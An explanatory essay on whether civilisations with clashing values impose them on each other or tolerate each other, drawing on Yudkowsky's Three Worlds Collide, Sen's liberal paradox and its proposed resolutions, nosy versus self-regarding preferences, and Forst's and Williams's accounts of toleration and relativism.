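# Whether civilisations with different values impose them or tolerate each other

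## The alien-contact story that raised the question

When two societies disagree about how to live, each can try to change the other, or each can keep to its own ways and leave the other alone. People have long asked which of these happens when religions or nations with different values meet. The same question arises for parties with much less in common, such as species that evolved around different stars. The two sides could also bargain, each giving up something at home in return for a change in the other.

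*Three Worlds Collide*, a short novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, brings together three species with clashing moralities. Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, serialised it in eight parts on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2009. He says he wrote it to illustrate some points about naturalistic metaethics, which looks within the natural world for what moral claims are about. The story had many admirers and many critics. Some critics thought the aliens' biology far-fetched. One made an objection more relevant to this report, that it was far-fetched for everybody in the story to want to interfere with everybody else.

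### The plot

A human ship from a rich and peaceful future goes to look at a star that has just flared up, and finds an alien vessel that has come for the same reason. The aliens send over what seems to be a large part of their civilisation's library. Within a day the crew have learned that a parent of this species may have a hundred children, and that the adults eat nearly all of them. By then the children can think and talk, and they run away and protest as the adults swallow them. A child's brain is made of hard crystal that takes about a month to break down in the stomach, and the child is probably in a lot of pain during that time. The crew call these aliens the Babyeaters.

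The Babyeaters love their children and think eating them is the noblest thing they do. Their distant ancestors kept each tribe's young in a common pen and could not grow enough food for them all. No parent gained by having fewer offspring, but a tribe that culled its young raised more of them successfully. So tribes came to punish any parent who hid a child or treated it leniently. The rest of Babyeater morality, including honour and friendship, developed from the emotions that evolved to enforce this rule. Their word for "good" means "to eat children". They have long had the technology to limit themselves to one birth each, but have chosen not to use it.

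Two of the human officers want to destroy the Babyeaters' ship at once and come back with an army to rescue the children. Their colleagues point out that the rescued children will grow up wanting to eat children of their own. Altering the species so that each parent has only one child would leave the adults loathing themselves, and the officers are reluctant to exterminate the aliens or rule them forever. Akon, who commands the human ship, refuses to fire on people who have not fired on him. The Babyeaters, who have had human texts to read, send a long, carefully composed poem arguing that humans ought to eat their babies too.

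Then a third ship arrives, from a species that thinks much faster than humans and has far better technology. Its members have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble among themselves, and they feel the suffering of others as their own. The translation program renders their name as the Maximum Fun-Fun Ultra Super Happy People, or Superhappies for short. They look at human life with something like the horror humans feel towards the Babyeaters. Akon protests that humans chose to live with pain. The Superhappy envoy answers that this choice matters less to her people's values than to his, and that human children never chose it anyway, since a child who is hurt just wants the hurt to stop. The humans have made the same argument about the Babyeater children.

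The Superhappies propose to change all three species. The Babyeaters will keep eating their young, but only before the young become conscious. Humans and Babyeaters will both lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble. In return, the Superhappies will acquire a sense of humour, make art that humans enjoy and learn to want more complicated pleasures. The humans and the Superhappies will also start to bear extra infants and eat most of them shortly before they become conscious, so that the Babyeaters get something too. The proposal has the form of a bargain, but the Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse it and intend to use force when they do. The humans could not resist them either. Still, Akon notices that the Superhappies have offered humanity more than his own crew ever thought of offering the Babyeaters.

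He accepts. The Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship and leave to prepare their campaign. The story then has two endings. In the "Normal Ending", humanity keeps the agreement. Many people kill themselves before the change, and some also kill their children. Akon steps into a Superhappy capsule and lives happily from then on. In the "True Ending", the Ship's Confessor, an officer whose job is to guard the crew's sanity, stuns Akon and takes command. The crew have discovered that one ship can blow up a star, which also destroys the faster-than-light routes that lead from it. They return to Huygens, the human colony that connects the meeting place with Earth, give its people less than four hours to leave, and destroy its sun. By the crew's count, they kill fifteen billion people. The Superhappies can no longer reach the rest of humanity, but they can still reach the Babyeaters.

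No one in either ending chooses to leave anyone else alone. The humans in the True Ending escape interference only because they have made themselves impossible to reach.

### Civilisations and their practices

The argument that followed is easier to understand once a few terms are defined. A *civilisation* is a large group of agents that can act together and has its own practices. A nation, a species or a society of AI systems may count, and the Superhappies certainly do, since one envoy can make promises for all of them. In the comments on the story's fifth chapter, *Three Worlds Decide*, a reader objected to this way of talking and asked since when species, rather than individuals, make decisions. The objection is fair, because Akon himself warns that he cannot speak for all humankind. A group can also act together while some of its members flee the others, as the Babyeater children do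 to avoid being eaten.

A *practice* is something a civilisation does at home, as distinct from what it does to others. Eating their own young is a practice of the Babyeaters, but shooting at a human ship would not be. *Imposition* means changing another civilisation's practice without its consent, by force, by threat or by altering its members. The Superhappies' plan to rebuild the Babyeater life cycle is imposition, even though they offer compensation. The Babyeaters' poem is *persuasion*, because its human readers are free to ignore it.

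*Non-interference*, or live and let live, means leaving other people's practices alone, whatever the motive. The novelist Peter Watts recommended the story to his readers in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* while it was still coming out, and one of them proposed going home, writing "here be dragons" next to the aliens' planet on the star map, and letting nobody in. That plan would be non-interference whether people followed it out of respect or fear.

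### The complaint that nobody lets anybody live

In a 2014 thread on the discussion site LessWrong, a reader said the hardest thing to believe in the story was that every species wanted to impose its morality on alien minds. The reader added that a live-and-let-live attitude exists among humans, even if it is not very popular, but is absent from the story.

Someone replied that the Babyeaters only ever tried to change minds by argument. That describes their actions accurately, but the same person admitted that they were also the weakest of the three civilisations, so their restraint may show very little about what they wanted. The story gives other reasons for suspicion. The Babyeaters execute their own heretics, and in their last war the users of the scientific method killed everyone who rejected it. A few of their science-fiction stories also feature monsters who do not eat their children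 and have to be exterminated.

The reader who had complained then argued that human cultures used to be good at letting strangers do as they pleased, until certain proselytising religions came along. Others disagreed. One person quoted the Book of Numbers, where Moses orders the killing of captive women and boys. Another cited the constant low-level warfare of peoples in the Amazon and New Guinea, along with the Vikings, the Mongols and the growth of the Roman Empire. The complainer protested that everybody had misread the point. Tribes of course fought over resources, the complainer said, but they cared little about how other tribes treated their own members.

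That distinction is right, and it answers most of the counterexamples, because an army can want a valley without caring how the people in it raise their children. But according to a further reply, tribes kept fighting for power and resources after the proselytising religions appeared, whatever they now claimed to be fighting for. If Mongol plunder does not count as imposing values, much holy war may not count either. Settling the question would require knowing how often peoples have cared about their neighbours' domestic customs and acted on that concern, which a list of conquests does not show.

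One participant in the same thread guessed that people impose their morality because they think everyone else is already bound by it, so that imposing it only means getting others to acknowledge a fact. The participant then wondered why anyone would wish to live and let live, since someone subject to a moral norm would surely want to know about it. The complainer replied that each side thinks it already knows, and that the savages are the ones who need to be shown the light. The argument also doesn't justify force, because wanting to know about a norm is only a reason to welcome persuasion.

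A reader opened a later LessWrong thread by asking what ethical theory the Babyeaters were supposed to illustrate. The main answer described an ethics as a rule that ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst. Even three outcomes can be ranked in six ways, and logic does not favour any of them. Humans, Babyeaters and Superhappies follow different rules, so each finds the others monstrous even though none of them has reasoned wrongly. This fits the story well, since the Confessor tells Akon much the same thing. He says the aliens are asking a different question, rather than giving different answers to the human question about what is right.

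In this account, different rankings lead to interference only because the rankings cover everything, including what happens in other people's homes and on other people's planets. Anyone who ranks all of this will have nosy preferences, which are preferences about what others do among themselves. Someone who ranked only their own affairs could find the Babyeaters incomprehensible and still have no quarrel with them.

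The 2014 complaint came back in this later thread. One participant liked the story but could not relate to its "universal morality" of forcing others to conform. They drew the opposite lesson, which was to stick to one's own ways, let others live as they are used to, and stay open to learning about each other. They also called the interfering attitude "untenable", arguing that a species that held it would be constantly at war with itself.

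### Motive, stability and justification

An opponent in the thread asked whether "untenable" meant that anyone with this attitude would die out or that someone could prove the attitude wrong. The opponent also asked, more than once, whether the claim was descriptive or prescriptive, and got the answer "Neither... Or maybe descriptive?" The two argued for several more rounds. They had trouble because "untenable" was being used for three separate claims, about what agents want, which arrangements last, and what agents ought to do.

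The 2014 complaint was about *motive*, meaning what agents want. The later one was too, in the end. Its author reduced it to a prediction that real humans who learned of the Babyeaters would express extreme indignation and then do nothing. Yudkowsky had already put this prediction into the story. The Confessor, who is more than five hundred years old and remembers a harsher age, tells Akon that people would be ready to act only while all they had to do was talk, and would get used to the eating of children once they had pictured what stopping it would require of them. Akon does not believe him. The plot does not settle which of them is right, because the Superhappies take over dealing with the Babyeaters, as a commenter on Watts's post observed with some disappointment.

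Real cases are also hard to interpret. In the comments on the third chapter, *The Super Happy People*, a reader pointed to female circumcision in Africa, which people elsewhere regard as an atrocity but do not go to war over. In the later LessWrong thread, the opponent pointed to centuries of violence over religion and ideology, and someone replied that the real causes were generally economic. The opponent also argued that people with limited resources cannot fight every evil they would like to end. So inaction may mean that people do not want to interfere, or only that they lack the resources. Even the Superhappies, the keenest reformers in the story, have limits. Their envoy says that if they met a species they could not "repair", they would alter their own sympathy so that its pain no longer hurt them.

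The story cannot be evidence about what real civilisations would want. In the comments on the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a reader called Carl argued that Babyeaters were unlikely to evolve, since tribes whose parents fed their own young separately would outgrow tribes with a common pen. He thought such improbable creatures made a poor warning. Yudkowsky maintained that the species was possible, but conceded that he had needed baby-eating aliens and had worked out their evolutionary history afterwards. Presumably he also needed aliens who would interfere with others. Carl did allow that evolution probably has many paths to civilisations at least as abhorrent as this one. If he is right, civilisations may find a lot to object to in each other, but what they would want to do about it remains open.

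The later thread had more to offer on which arrangements are stable. The opponent accepted that a group which picks fights runs a greater risk of destruction, but added that imposing its norms on others also spreads them. These effects work against each other, and neither participant could tell which was larger. Another participant, arguing from the weaker side's position, said that humans would be entirely justified in treating the Superhappies as mortal enemies, as the Babyeaters would be in treating humans that way. On this view, any deal the weaker party signs is appeasement and lasts only as long as the threat behind it, so civilisations would do better to leave each other alone and deal only by mutual consent. Someone replied that the suffering the Babyeaters cause might outweigh everything good about humanity. That may be true, but it is no reason to expect a forced settlement to hold,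 as the participant who had argued for mutual consent pointed out when asking how the reply was responsive.

Which model is the better description depends on whether agents want to change each other's practices and on what sort of arrangement persists once they have met. The answer to the first question does not settle the second. Two civilisations that long to reform each other might keep the peace for a thousand years because neither could win a war, while two with no interest in each other's customs might fight over a river.

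Much of the argument over the story has been about *justification*, or what agents ought to do, which is a different question. One participant said in 2014 that the Superhappies were right. According to *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* on All The Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, one of the most common reactions to the story is that the ending in which humanity submits is the better one. Watts warned his commenters that treating one's own cultural baseline as a universal standard is very dangerous. A commenter on his post replied that one can judge between moralities by learning what each life is like from the inside, including the lives of the eaten children. The reader who brought up female circumcision opposed a war on the Babyeaters partly because the next species to disagree with humanity might be stronger, and humans would have to think about how they wanted it to behave.

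None of these arguments bears much on how often civilisations impose their values or how long they leave each other in peace. Imposition could be both common and wrong. Anyone who thinks somebody should have rescued the Babyeater children would still call non-interference a disgrace, even if it were the norm and lasted for millions of years.

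## Preferences about what other people do

A *self-regarding* preference is about one's own life or, for a civilisation, its own practices. A *nosy* preference is about other people's lives, and an agent can hold one even if nothing those people do ever reaches it. The Superhappies had a self-regarding preference for living without pain and a nosy preference that human children should live without it too. Someone who complains about a neighbour's bonfire because the smoke comes in at the window isn't being nosy, but they would be if they still complained when the smoke never reached them.

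### Rivals and critics

Fighting over resources is different from objecting to how others live, as the reader who complained about the story insisted. Two civilisations can do either, both or neither.

| | Neither minds how the other lives | At least one hates how the other lives |
|---|---|---|
| **They want different things** | Two species live around distant stars. Each finds the other's marriage customs odd and gives them no further thought. | The Superhappies ask humans for no territory, but cannot bear that human children feel pain. |
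| **They want the same thing** | Two herding peoples fight over a valley. Neither cares how the other brings up its children. | Two empires claim one star, and each thinks the other's treatment of its young is an atrocity. |

The herders would stop fighting if somebody found a second valley, but a second star would not end the Superhappies' quarrel with humans, because human children would still be getting hurt.

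Observers often can't tell someone's motive from conduct alone. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) discusses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a state law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may support the exclusion because it improves his own chances of a place, because he despises black people, or for both reasons. Dworkin calls the wish for better odds a *personal* preference and the contempt an *external* preference, meaning one about which goods and opportunities other people should get.

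The distinction depends on what counts as a person's own good. Chang points out that if it includes the satisfaction of seeing other people live properly, every external preference is also a personal one. He suggests that Dworkin must have had something narrower in mind, perhaps only what a person physically experiences. The Superhappies illustrate the difficulty because they feel the suffering of others as their own, so human pain does reach them in a way.

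Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, distinguishes *sympathy*, where another person's condition affects how one feels, from *commitment*, where one objects on moral or political grounds. Chang also uses this distinction. Both can make an agent nosy, but an agent can end the nosiness that comes from sympathy by changing its own feelings, without interfering with the other party. The Superhappies said they would dull their own sympathy if they ever met a species they could not repair. The human officers who wanted to rescue the Babyeater children would hardly have seen a drug that stopped them minding as a solution.

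### One book and two readers

Nosy preferences cause trouble even where nobody uses force. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the common complaint that majority voting is illiberal because a majority can overrule people on matters that are their own business. He proved that the Pareto principle, which is much weaker, has the same fault. This principle holds that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society should not choose the one they all like less.

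Sen's example has two men and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man have it. In the version given by the economist Kotaro Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, he fears how the other man might behave afterwards. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because it would educate him. Otherwise he would like to read it himself, and he thinks the worst outcome is for nobody to read it. From best to worst, their rankings are:

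- **Prude:** nobody reads, prude reads, lewd man reads.
- **Lewd man:** prude reads, lewd man reads, nobody reads.

Each man now gets one protected choice, which the other cannot overrule. The prude decides whether he reads the book or nobody does, and the lewd man decides the same for himself.

1. The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and the choice is his. So "nobody reads" beats "prude reads".
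2. The lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it, and that choice is his. So "lewd man reads" beats "nobody reads".
3. Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. So, by the Pareto principle, "prude reads" beats "lewd man reads".

The three results form a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, it either overrules one man about what he himself reads or goes against a preference both men share.

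Sen's theorem generalises this. No social choice rule can work for every possible combination of preferences, obey the Pareto principle, and give at least two people one protected choice each. The book proves the theorem for protected choices that have one outcome in common, as the two here share "nobody reads". If both people's protected choices were between the same two outcomes, the choices would conflict whenever the two people disagreed.

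An example by Julian Blau, which Suzumura retells, covers the remaining case, where the protected choices have no outcome in common. There are four outcomes, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. Mr A decides between *x* and *y*, and Mr B decides between *z* and *w*. Mr A ranks them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, while Mr B ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Mr A's choice makes *x* beat *y*, and Mr B's makes *z* beat *w*. Both men prefer *y* to *z* and *w* to *x*. So *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, *z* beats *w*, and *w* beats *x*. Adding more people doesn't help, because they might all prefer *y* to *z* and *w* to *x* too.

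Suzumura calls the logic of the theorem "beyond any doubt", so anyone who dislikes the result has to give up one of its premises.

The cycle depends on nosiness. If each man cares only about his own reading, the prude is happy as long as he doesn't read the book, and the lewd man is happy only if he gets to read it. Both are therefore happy if the lewd man reads it, and both prefer this to the prude reading it.

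### The same cycle between civilisations

A practice can go on in two places at once, unlike a single copy of a book. Imagine two civilisations that disagree about bodily pain. The Keepers feel it and think it gives life its depth. The Menders have removed it from their own people and think every painful life is a failure. Each would rather keep its own practice, but each cares even more about the other's. They rank the four possible outcomes like this, with 1 as the best:

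| Outcome | Keepers | Menders |
|---|---|---|
| Both feel pain | 1 | 4 |
| Only the Menders feel pain | 2 | 2 |
| Only the Keepers feel pain | 3 | 3 |
| Neither feels pain | 4 | 1 |

If each civilisation decides whether its own people feel pain, every outcome loses to another. The Keepers would choose to feel pain, so "only the Keepers feel pain" beats "neither". The Menders would choose not to, so "neither" beats "only the Menders". But both civilisations prefer "only the Menders" to "only the Keepers", so these three outcomes form a cycle. "Both" loses to "only the Keepers", because the Menders would remove their own pain.

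If the two leave each other alone, only the Keepers feel pain, as at the start. Both would rather swap, with the lovers of pain giving it up and the haters of pain taking it back, because each side minds the other's way of life more than it values its own. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up with a result they like less than one they could have reached together. Suzumura credits another writer, Fine, with noticing how closely Sen's paradox resembles this game.

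The theorem undermines one common defence of non-interference, that it gives everybody the best they can get without hurting anyone else. If the Keepers and the Menders are both nosy enough, they can agree on something they would both like better than leaving each other alone. The theorem doesn't predict that they will fight.

### When disapproval becomes meddling

The prude and the Keepers are unusually nosy. According to Suzumura, Blau (1975) proposed measuring this by defining people as *meddlesome* if they care less about their own protected choice than about thwarting what the other person wants in theirs.

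Blau needs only rankings to make this comparison. The prude ranks "nobody reads" first, "prude reads" second and "lewd man reads" last. The drop from first to last includes the drop from first to second, so the prude minds the lewd man's reading more than his own. The same comparison shows that the lewd man is meddlesome too.

When two people have one protected choice each, and neither is indifferent between any two outcomes, a cycle can arise only if both are meddlesome. If a cycle used only Mr A's protected choice and the preferences he shares with Mr B, every step would follow Mr A's own ranking, which cannot loop back on itself. The same holds for Mr B, so the cycle has to use both protected choices. The shared preferences that connect them then place each man's own choice inside a wider gap in his ranking, which is what Blau means by meddling.

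So ordinary disapproval does not cause the paradox. Suppose the Keepers still hated the Menders' painless lives but would not give up their own pain to change them. They would prefer things as they are to the swap, so non-interference would no longer prevent anything that both civilisations wanted.

This escape works whenever at least one side minds its own business, but it doesn't help in the hardest cases, where two civilisations are both desperate to reform each other. The measure also doesn't capture how large the steps in a ranking are. It can show that the Menders care more about the Keepers' pain than about their own, but not whether they would give up a moon or half their worlds to end it.

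### Bargaining rights away

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1974) kept the Pareto principle and let people give up their protected choices. He appealed to a tradition of free contract, in which people can trade their rights for something they want more. Under his rule, someone waives a right when using it would set off a chain of responses that leaves them no better off than not using it. If the prude refuses to read the book, the lewd man will take it, which the prude likes less than reading it himself. So the prude waives his right and reads it, which the lewd man also prefers to having the book himself.

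In Gibbard's own example, Mr A wants white bedroom walls for himself and Mr B, while Mr B wants yellow walls for both, and each cares more about the other's bedroom than his own. Their rankings have the same pattern as those of the Keepers and the Menders. Gibbard's rule gives Mr A yellow walls and Mr B white ones. Suzumura finds this "rather hard to swallow" and asks why anyone should end up with walls they would dislike whatever colour the other man had.

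One answer is that both men prefer this arrangement to each having the colour he likes. That is a good answer for two adults choosing paint, but a weaker one for civilisations, because the Keepers' government might agree to the swap on behalf of millions of Keepers who care about their own pain and have never thought about the Menders.

Gibbard's rule also stops working after a small change. Jerry Kelly proposed what seems a sensible correction, that people should waive a right only when using it would leave them worse off, rather than merely no better off. Suzumura proved that no rule can satisfy Kelly's version for every possible set of preferences.

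Gibbard found another difficulty, which doesn't involve the Pareto principle. Suppose the Keepers wanted only to live as the Menders do, while the Menders wanted only to be different from the Keepers. If both feel pain, the Menders will remove theirs. The Keepers will then copy them, the Menders will bring their pain back, and the Keepers will follow. Each civilisation controls only its own practice, yet in every outcome one of them wants to change. One response is to protect a choice only when a civilisation would make it whatever the other did. This rule prevents the endless switching, but the Keepers and the Menders of the table already have preferences of that kind, so their cycle remains.

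In the model where civilisations trade concessions over their practices, the basic trade is to give up a protected choice for a moral reason. Gibbard's rule shows that such a trade can be rational for both parties even when it looks perverse to outsiders.

### Declining to press a preference

Sen's own proposal, from 1976, keeps the protected choices and limits the Pareto principle. It depends on the difference between having a preference and wanting it to count. The prude may prefer reading the book himself to letting the lewd man read it, and still think this preference should not count, because what the lewd man reads is his own business.

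Suzumura makes the idea precise by combining what each person wants in their own protected choice into an order. In the book case the order, from best to worst, is "lewd man reads", "nobody reads", "prude reads". A *liberal*, in Suzumura's sense, asks society to count only those of their preferences that fit an order of this kind. The prude's wish to read the book rather than let the lewd man have it does not fit, so a liberal prude withdraws it. The two men then no longer count as unanimous on that point, so the cycle breaks and the lewd man gets the book.

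One liberal is enough. The Pareto principle applies only when everybody agrees, so one person can block it by holding back. That person could equally be the lewd man. A liberal gives up nothing in their own protected choice, because their preferences there always fit the order. In the wall case, each man gets the colour he likes. If either the Keepers or the Menders were liberal in this sense, each civilisation would keep its own practice.

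This comes close to what people usually mean by tolerance, which also involves holding back from acting on one's objections. One drawback is that the liberal prude knowingly blocks an outcome that both men would prefer. The result can also depend on who is liberal. In Blau's example with four outcomes, it can be *x* if Mr A is the liberal and *z* if Mr B is. And the method works only if somebody is willing to be liberal, which the Keepers and the Menders can hardly take for granted in each other.

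Suzumura offers another solution, based on comparing how well off people are. People lose a protected choice when the alternative is better for whoever would be worst off. In his example, Mr B is disabled and everyone agrees that he is worse off than Mr A whatever happens, so Mr A gives way. But the method assumes that everyone shares a single ranking of what it would be like to be each person in each outcome, and civilisations with different values are especially unlikely to share one. The Menders would say that every Keeper is badly off, and the Keepers would say the same about every Mender.

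### Leaving nosy preferences out of the count

Dworkin and the economist John Harsanyi instead came to nosy preferences by thinking about utilitarianism, the view that society should bring about the greatest total of happiness or satisfied preferences. Chang introduces the problem with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a majority is so prejudiced against a small minority that it dislikes even knowing they are there. The greatest total might then come from removing the minority.

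R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by saying that no actual Nazis had desires strong enough to outweigh the suffering of their victims. Chang replies that however mild the prejudice, some ratio of persecutors to victims would make the sum favour persecution. This is a serious worry for civilisations because their populations could differ enormously. Trillions of people who each slightly disliked the customs of one small planet could outweigh everybody living on it. Counting such dislikes at a fixed discount would only change the number of people needed, so Chang argues for excluding them altogether.

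Dworkin would count only personal preferences. Harsanyi at first left out moral preferences and antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy and malice, but kept altruistic ones. He later accepted excluding all external preferences. In Sen's example, if society ignores each man's preferences about what the other reads, the two men no longer agree that the prude should have the book, and the cycle disappears. Harsanyi's earlier rule might leave the cycle in place, since kindness may be why the lewd man wants the prude to read the book and why the prude wants to spare him from it.

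Dworkin's first reason for the exclusion was that counting external preferences amounts to double counting, because people's chances would depend partly on whether others respect their way of life. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving these preferences out seems more like undercounting the people who hold them, and Dworkin later said he meant "double counting" only as a summary of his argument. His second, more interesting reason concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied. That wish is itself a theory about whose preferences matter, and the theory is false if utilitarianism is true. A utilitarian who tried to satisfy the wish would therefore be working against utilitarianism.

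Chang doesn't think this is a contradiction, since one can believe a theory is false and still count the wishes of people who hold it. But he finds the position awkward. It turns the utilitarian partly into a political pollster, who makes some people's lives worse because an opinion about them is popular.

Dworkin's exclusion removes too much. It discards kind preferences as well as malicious ones, and an egalitarian's hope for a fairer society as well as a Nazi's hope for a crueller one. Dworkin would even ignore an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang would count that wish, because it concerns how the ascetic lives. In his version, moral convictions count when they shape a person's own life, but not when they are about how others should live. He would therefore count the Keepers' love of their own pain, even if it came from a theory that everyone ought to suffer,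 but not their wish for the Menders to suffer.

The Babyeater children's wish not to be eaten still counts in full under any of these exclusions, because it is about their own lives. The exclusions remove only the human onlookers' horror. Eating the young is a domestic matter for the Babyeaters as a civilisation, but it is not a private matter for the parent, because it harms the child. John Stuart Mill's principle, which Chang quotes, permits the use of power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. That principle protects individuals, so a civilisation that claims the same protection for all its practices has to explain why it may speak for the members whom those practices hurt.

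### Values that apply everywhere

Some nosy preferences are simple distaste, but others follow from what an agent thinks is good. An agent with a *universal-scope value* considers an outcome good or bad wherever it occurs. If the agent thinks pain is bad in this sense, it thinks pain is just as bad on a planet no one will ever visit. A local value is about one place or group, like the wish that one's own village keep its harvest festival.

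Agents with a universal-scope value will have nosy preferences whenever other people's practices affect the thing they value. But agents can also have nosy preferences without holding a universal-scope value. For example, a nation might insist that a former colony keep speaking the nation's language, but not care what anyone else speaks.

A utilitarian's values have universal scope almost by definition, since Hare describes utilitarianism as giving equal weight to the equal interests of everybody. Utilitarians therefore have nosy preferences, but different kinds of utilitarian want different things for other people. Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person, except when those wants rest on mistakes or muddled thinking. A utilitarian of his kind would want the Keepers to have their pain, provided they would still want it after thinking clearly.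 A utilitarian who cared only about pleasure and pain would want the pain gone, and the Keepers would see that utilitarian as very much like a Mender. Both kinds of utilitarian would object to what happens to the Babyeater children.

A religious missionary is harder to classify, because missionaries can want different things. One may want everybody to be saved. That preference is nosy and universal in scope, but if salvation requires sincere belief, force cannot satisfy it and only persuasion can. Another may want everyone to obey a divine law, sincerely or not, which force could achieve. A third may mainly want to fulfil a duty to preach, which is a self-regarding aim even though it involves other people. One way to tell whether the aim is self-regarding is to imagine that people had converted on their own before the missionary arrived. A missionary who wanted them saved would be delighted,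 but one who only wanted to preach would be disappointed.

Someone who loves a local tradition may leave other communities alone but interfere in their own. A person who loves the songs of one valley has no reason to mind what people sing in the next. If loud music from the next valley drowned out the songs, objecting to it would be like objecting to the bonfire smoke. But traditions need people to carry them on, so the same person cares a great deal whether the neighbours' children learn the songs. A child who would rather not learn them may find this as intrusive as missionary work.

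Some traditionalists also believe that every people should keep its own traditions. This too is a universal-scope value, although it sounds like the opposite of wanting to impose. Such a traditionalist would be unhappy if the Menders freely adopted the Keepers' way of life, and might even want to stop them.

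## What tolerance requires

A civilisation that hates how its neighbours live may still leave them alone, and its reasons matter. If the Menders never interfere with the Keepers, they may have decided that the Keepers' pain is not their business, or they may lack the warships to intervene.

### Objecting and holding back

In 1976 the political theorist Preston King broke tolerance down into components. The philosopher Rainer Forst uses three in *Toleration*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A tolerant agent *objects* to a practice, has a reason for *accepting* it that outweighs the objection, and recognises a limit beyond which it will *reject* the practice.

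A tolerant Mender, for example, thinks that a life with pain in it is a failure, but she cares more about the principle that no people may rebuild another by force. She holds back because of that principle, though she dislikes pain as much as ever. If the Keepers began torturing people who had asked for painless bodies, she might decide that they had gone too far and stop tolerating them. She would still have to choose between protesting, stopping trade and going to war.

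The three parts can rest on reasons of the same kind or of different kinds. In an example from Forst, a believer objects to another religion as false but puts up with it for the sake of peace until it becomes blasphemous. Someone else might have the same religious objection but tolerate the religion out of respect for religious liberty until it causes bodily injury. So people who are told to be tolerant still have to work out what to tolerate from their other values.

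Tolerance requires an objection, since an agent without one is only indifferent or approving. Bernard Williams, in *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?* (1996), describes how some Europeans became sceptical of every church after the wars of religion, while others decided that God did not much mind how Christians worshipped. Both groups stopped persecuting people, but neither was tolerant in the strict sense, because they no longer strongly disapproved of what they allowed. Williams adds that a gay couple would probably be insulted to hear that their neighbours "tolerated" them.

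People who put up with something only because they cannot stop it aren't tolerating it. Tolerance usually implies the power to interfere, although Forst would also count a powerless minority as tolerant if it would leave others alone after gaining power. That seems fair to the minority, but nobody can check in advance what it would do with power, and the same is true of the Babyeaters.

These attitudes look the same from outside until one side grows stronger.

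| Why a civilisation leaves a practice alone | What it will probably do once it is much stronger |
|---|---|
| It doesn't care about the practice (indifference) | Go on ignoring it |
| It likes the practice (approval) | Leave it alone, and perhaps defend it against others |
| It objects but could not win a fight (weakness) | Interfere |
| It objects but thinks it has no right to interfere (tolerance) | Leave it alone, unless the practice passes the limit |

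An indifferent civilisation can go on leaving its neighbours alone however the balance of power changes. But it may interfere if it learns something about them that horrifies it, because it has no settled reason to hold back. A tolerant civilisation has already had to find such a reason, because it objects to some of what its neighbours do.

### Permission, coexistence, respect and esteem

Forst distinguishes four conceptions of tolerance. In the *permission* conception, an authority lets a minority live by its own beliefs as long as the minority accepts its lower position. Empires have often worked this way. According to Walzer, a political theorist, imperial officials usually stayed out of the internal life of the communities they ruled as long as taxes came in and the peace held. The minority depends on the authority's continued goodwill. In a lecture printed in Papers on Parliament (1999),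 the political theorist Chandran Kukathas recalls that the Edict of Nantes gave French Protestants a legal existence in 1598 and guaranteed that it would never be revoked. The Crown revoked it in 1685, on the ground that France no longer had any Protestants.

The *coexistence* conception applies to groups of roughly equal power. Each prefers peace to a damaging fight, so they agree to leave each other alone. Forst gives the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 as an example. He warns that this arrangement may not be stable, since a group that becomes stronger may see no reason to stay tolerant. Williams would not call this tolerance, because he thinks a tolerant agent must believe that the other side has a right to be left alone. The disagreement is mostly about the word "tolerance". Predicting a civilisation's conduct requires knowing whether its reason for holding back would still apply if the balance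 of power changed.

In the *respect* conception, people who disagree deeply about how to live still regard each other as political equals and want common rules that both sides can accept. They may disagree about what equality requires. One version keeps religious and cultural differences out of public life, as French authorities did when they held that headscarves had no place in state schools. Another allows exceptions, because a rule that looks neutral is easier for some ways of life to follow than for others. Civilisations without a common government would need few shared rules, but they could have some about trade, travel and the treatment of visitors.

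The *esteem* conception is more demanding, because each side has to see something valuable in the other's way of life while still thinking its own is better. The Menders might come to admire the Keepers' courage and their poetry about suffering. Such esteem would probably last, but it covers few practices, and it gives a civilisation no reason to tolerate neighbours whose customs it finds entirely repulsive.

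Forst argues that a racist should give up his racist beliefs rather than learn to restrain them. If tolerance required only restraint, he would become more tolerant the more he hated people, provided he never acted on it. Likewise, a civilisation that objected to its neighbours only because it thought them an inferior species might need to give up that belief rather than learn to tolerate them.

### If there is no universal morality

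One common defence of live and let live is that no morality applies to everybody, so no society has any business judging another. Williams, in *Interlude*, a chapter of his 1972 introduction to ethics, calls this "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". He sets it out as three claims:

1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. A practice is right for a society when it helps that society to function.
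3. Therefore it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

The third claim, the argument's conclusion, contradicts the first. It is a universal moral rule, since "wrong" is meant to apply to people in every society, but according to the first claim no moral word can be used that way.

Williams traces how people who say that nobody can make moral judgements across societies end up making one without noticing. They begin by saying that human sacrifice was right *for* the Ashanti, a people of West Africa. They take this to mean that it was right *among* the Ashanti, and then that human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right. They conclude that outsiders had no business interfering.

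A relativist could try to repair the argument by claiming only that interference is wrong for the society that interferes. Under the argument's second claim, this means that interfering makes that society function worse. That is sometimes true, but an empire that needed plunder to survive, or a crusade to keep its nobles from fighting each other, might function much better if it interfered, so conquest would be right for that empire.

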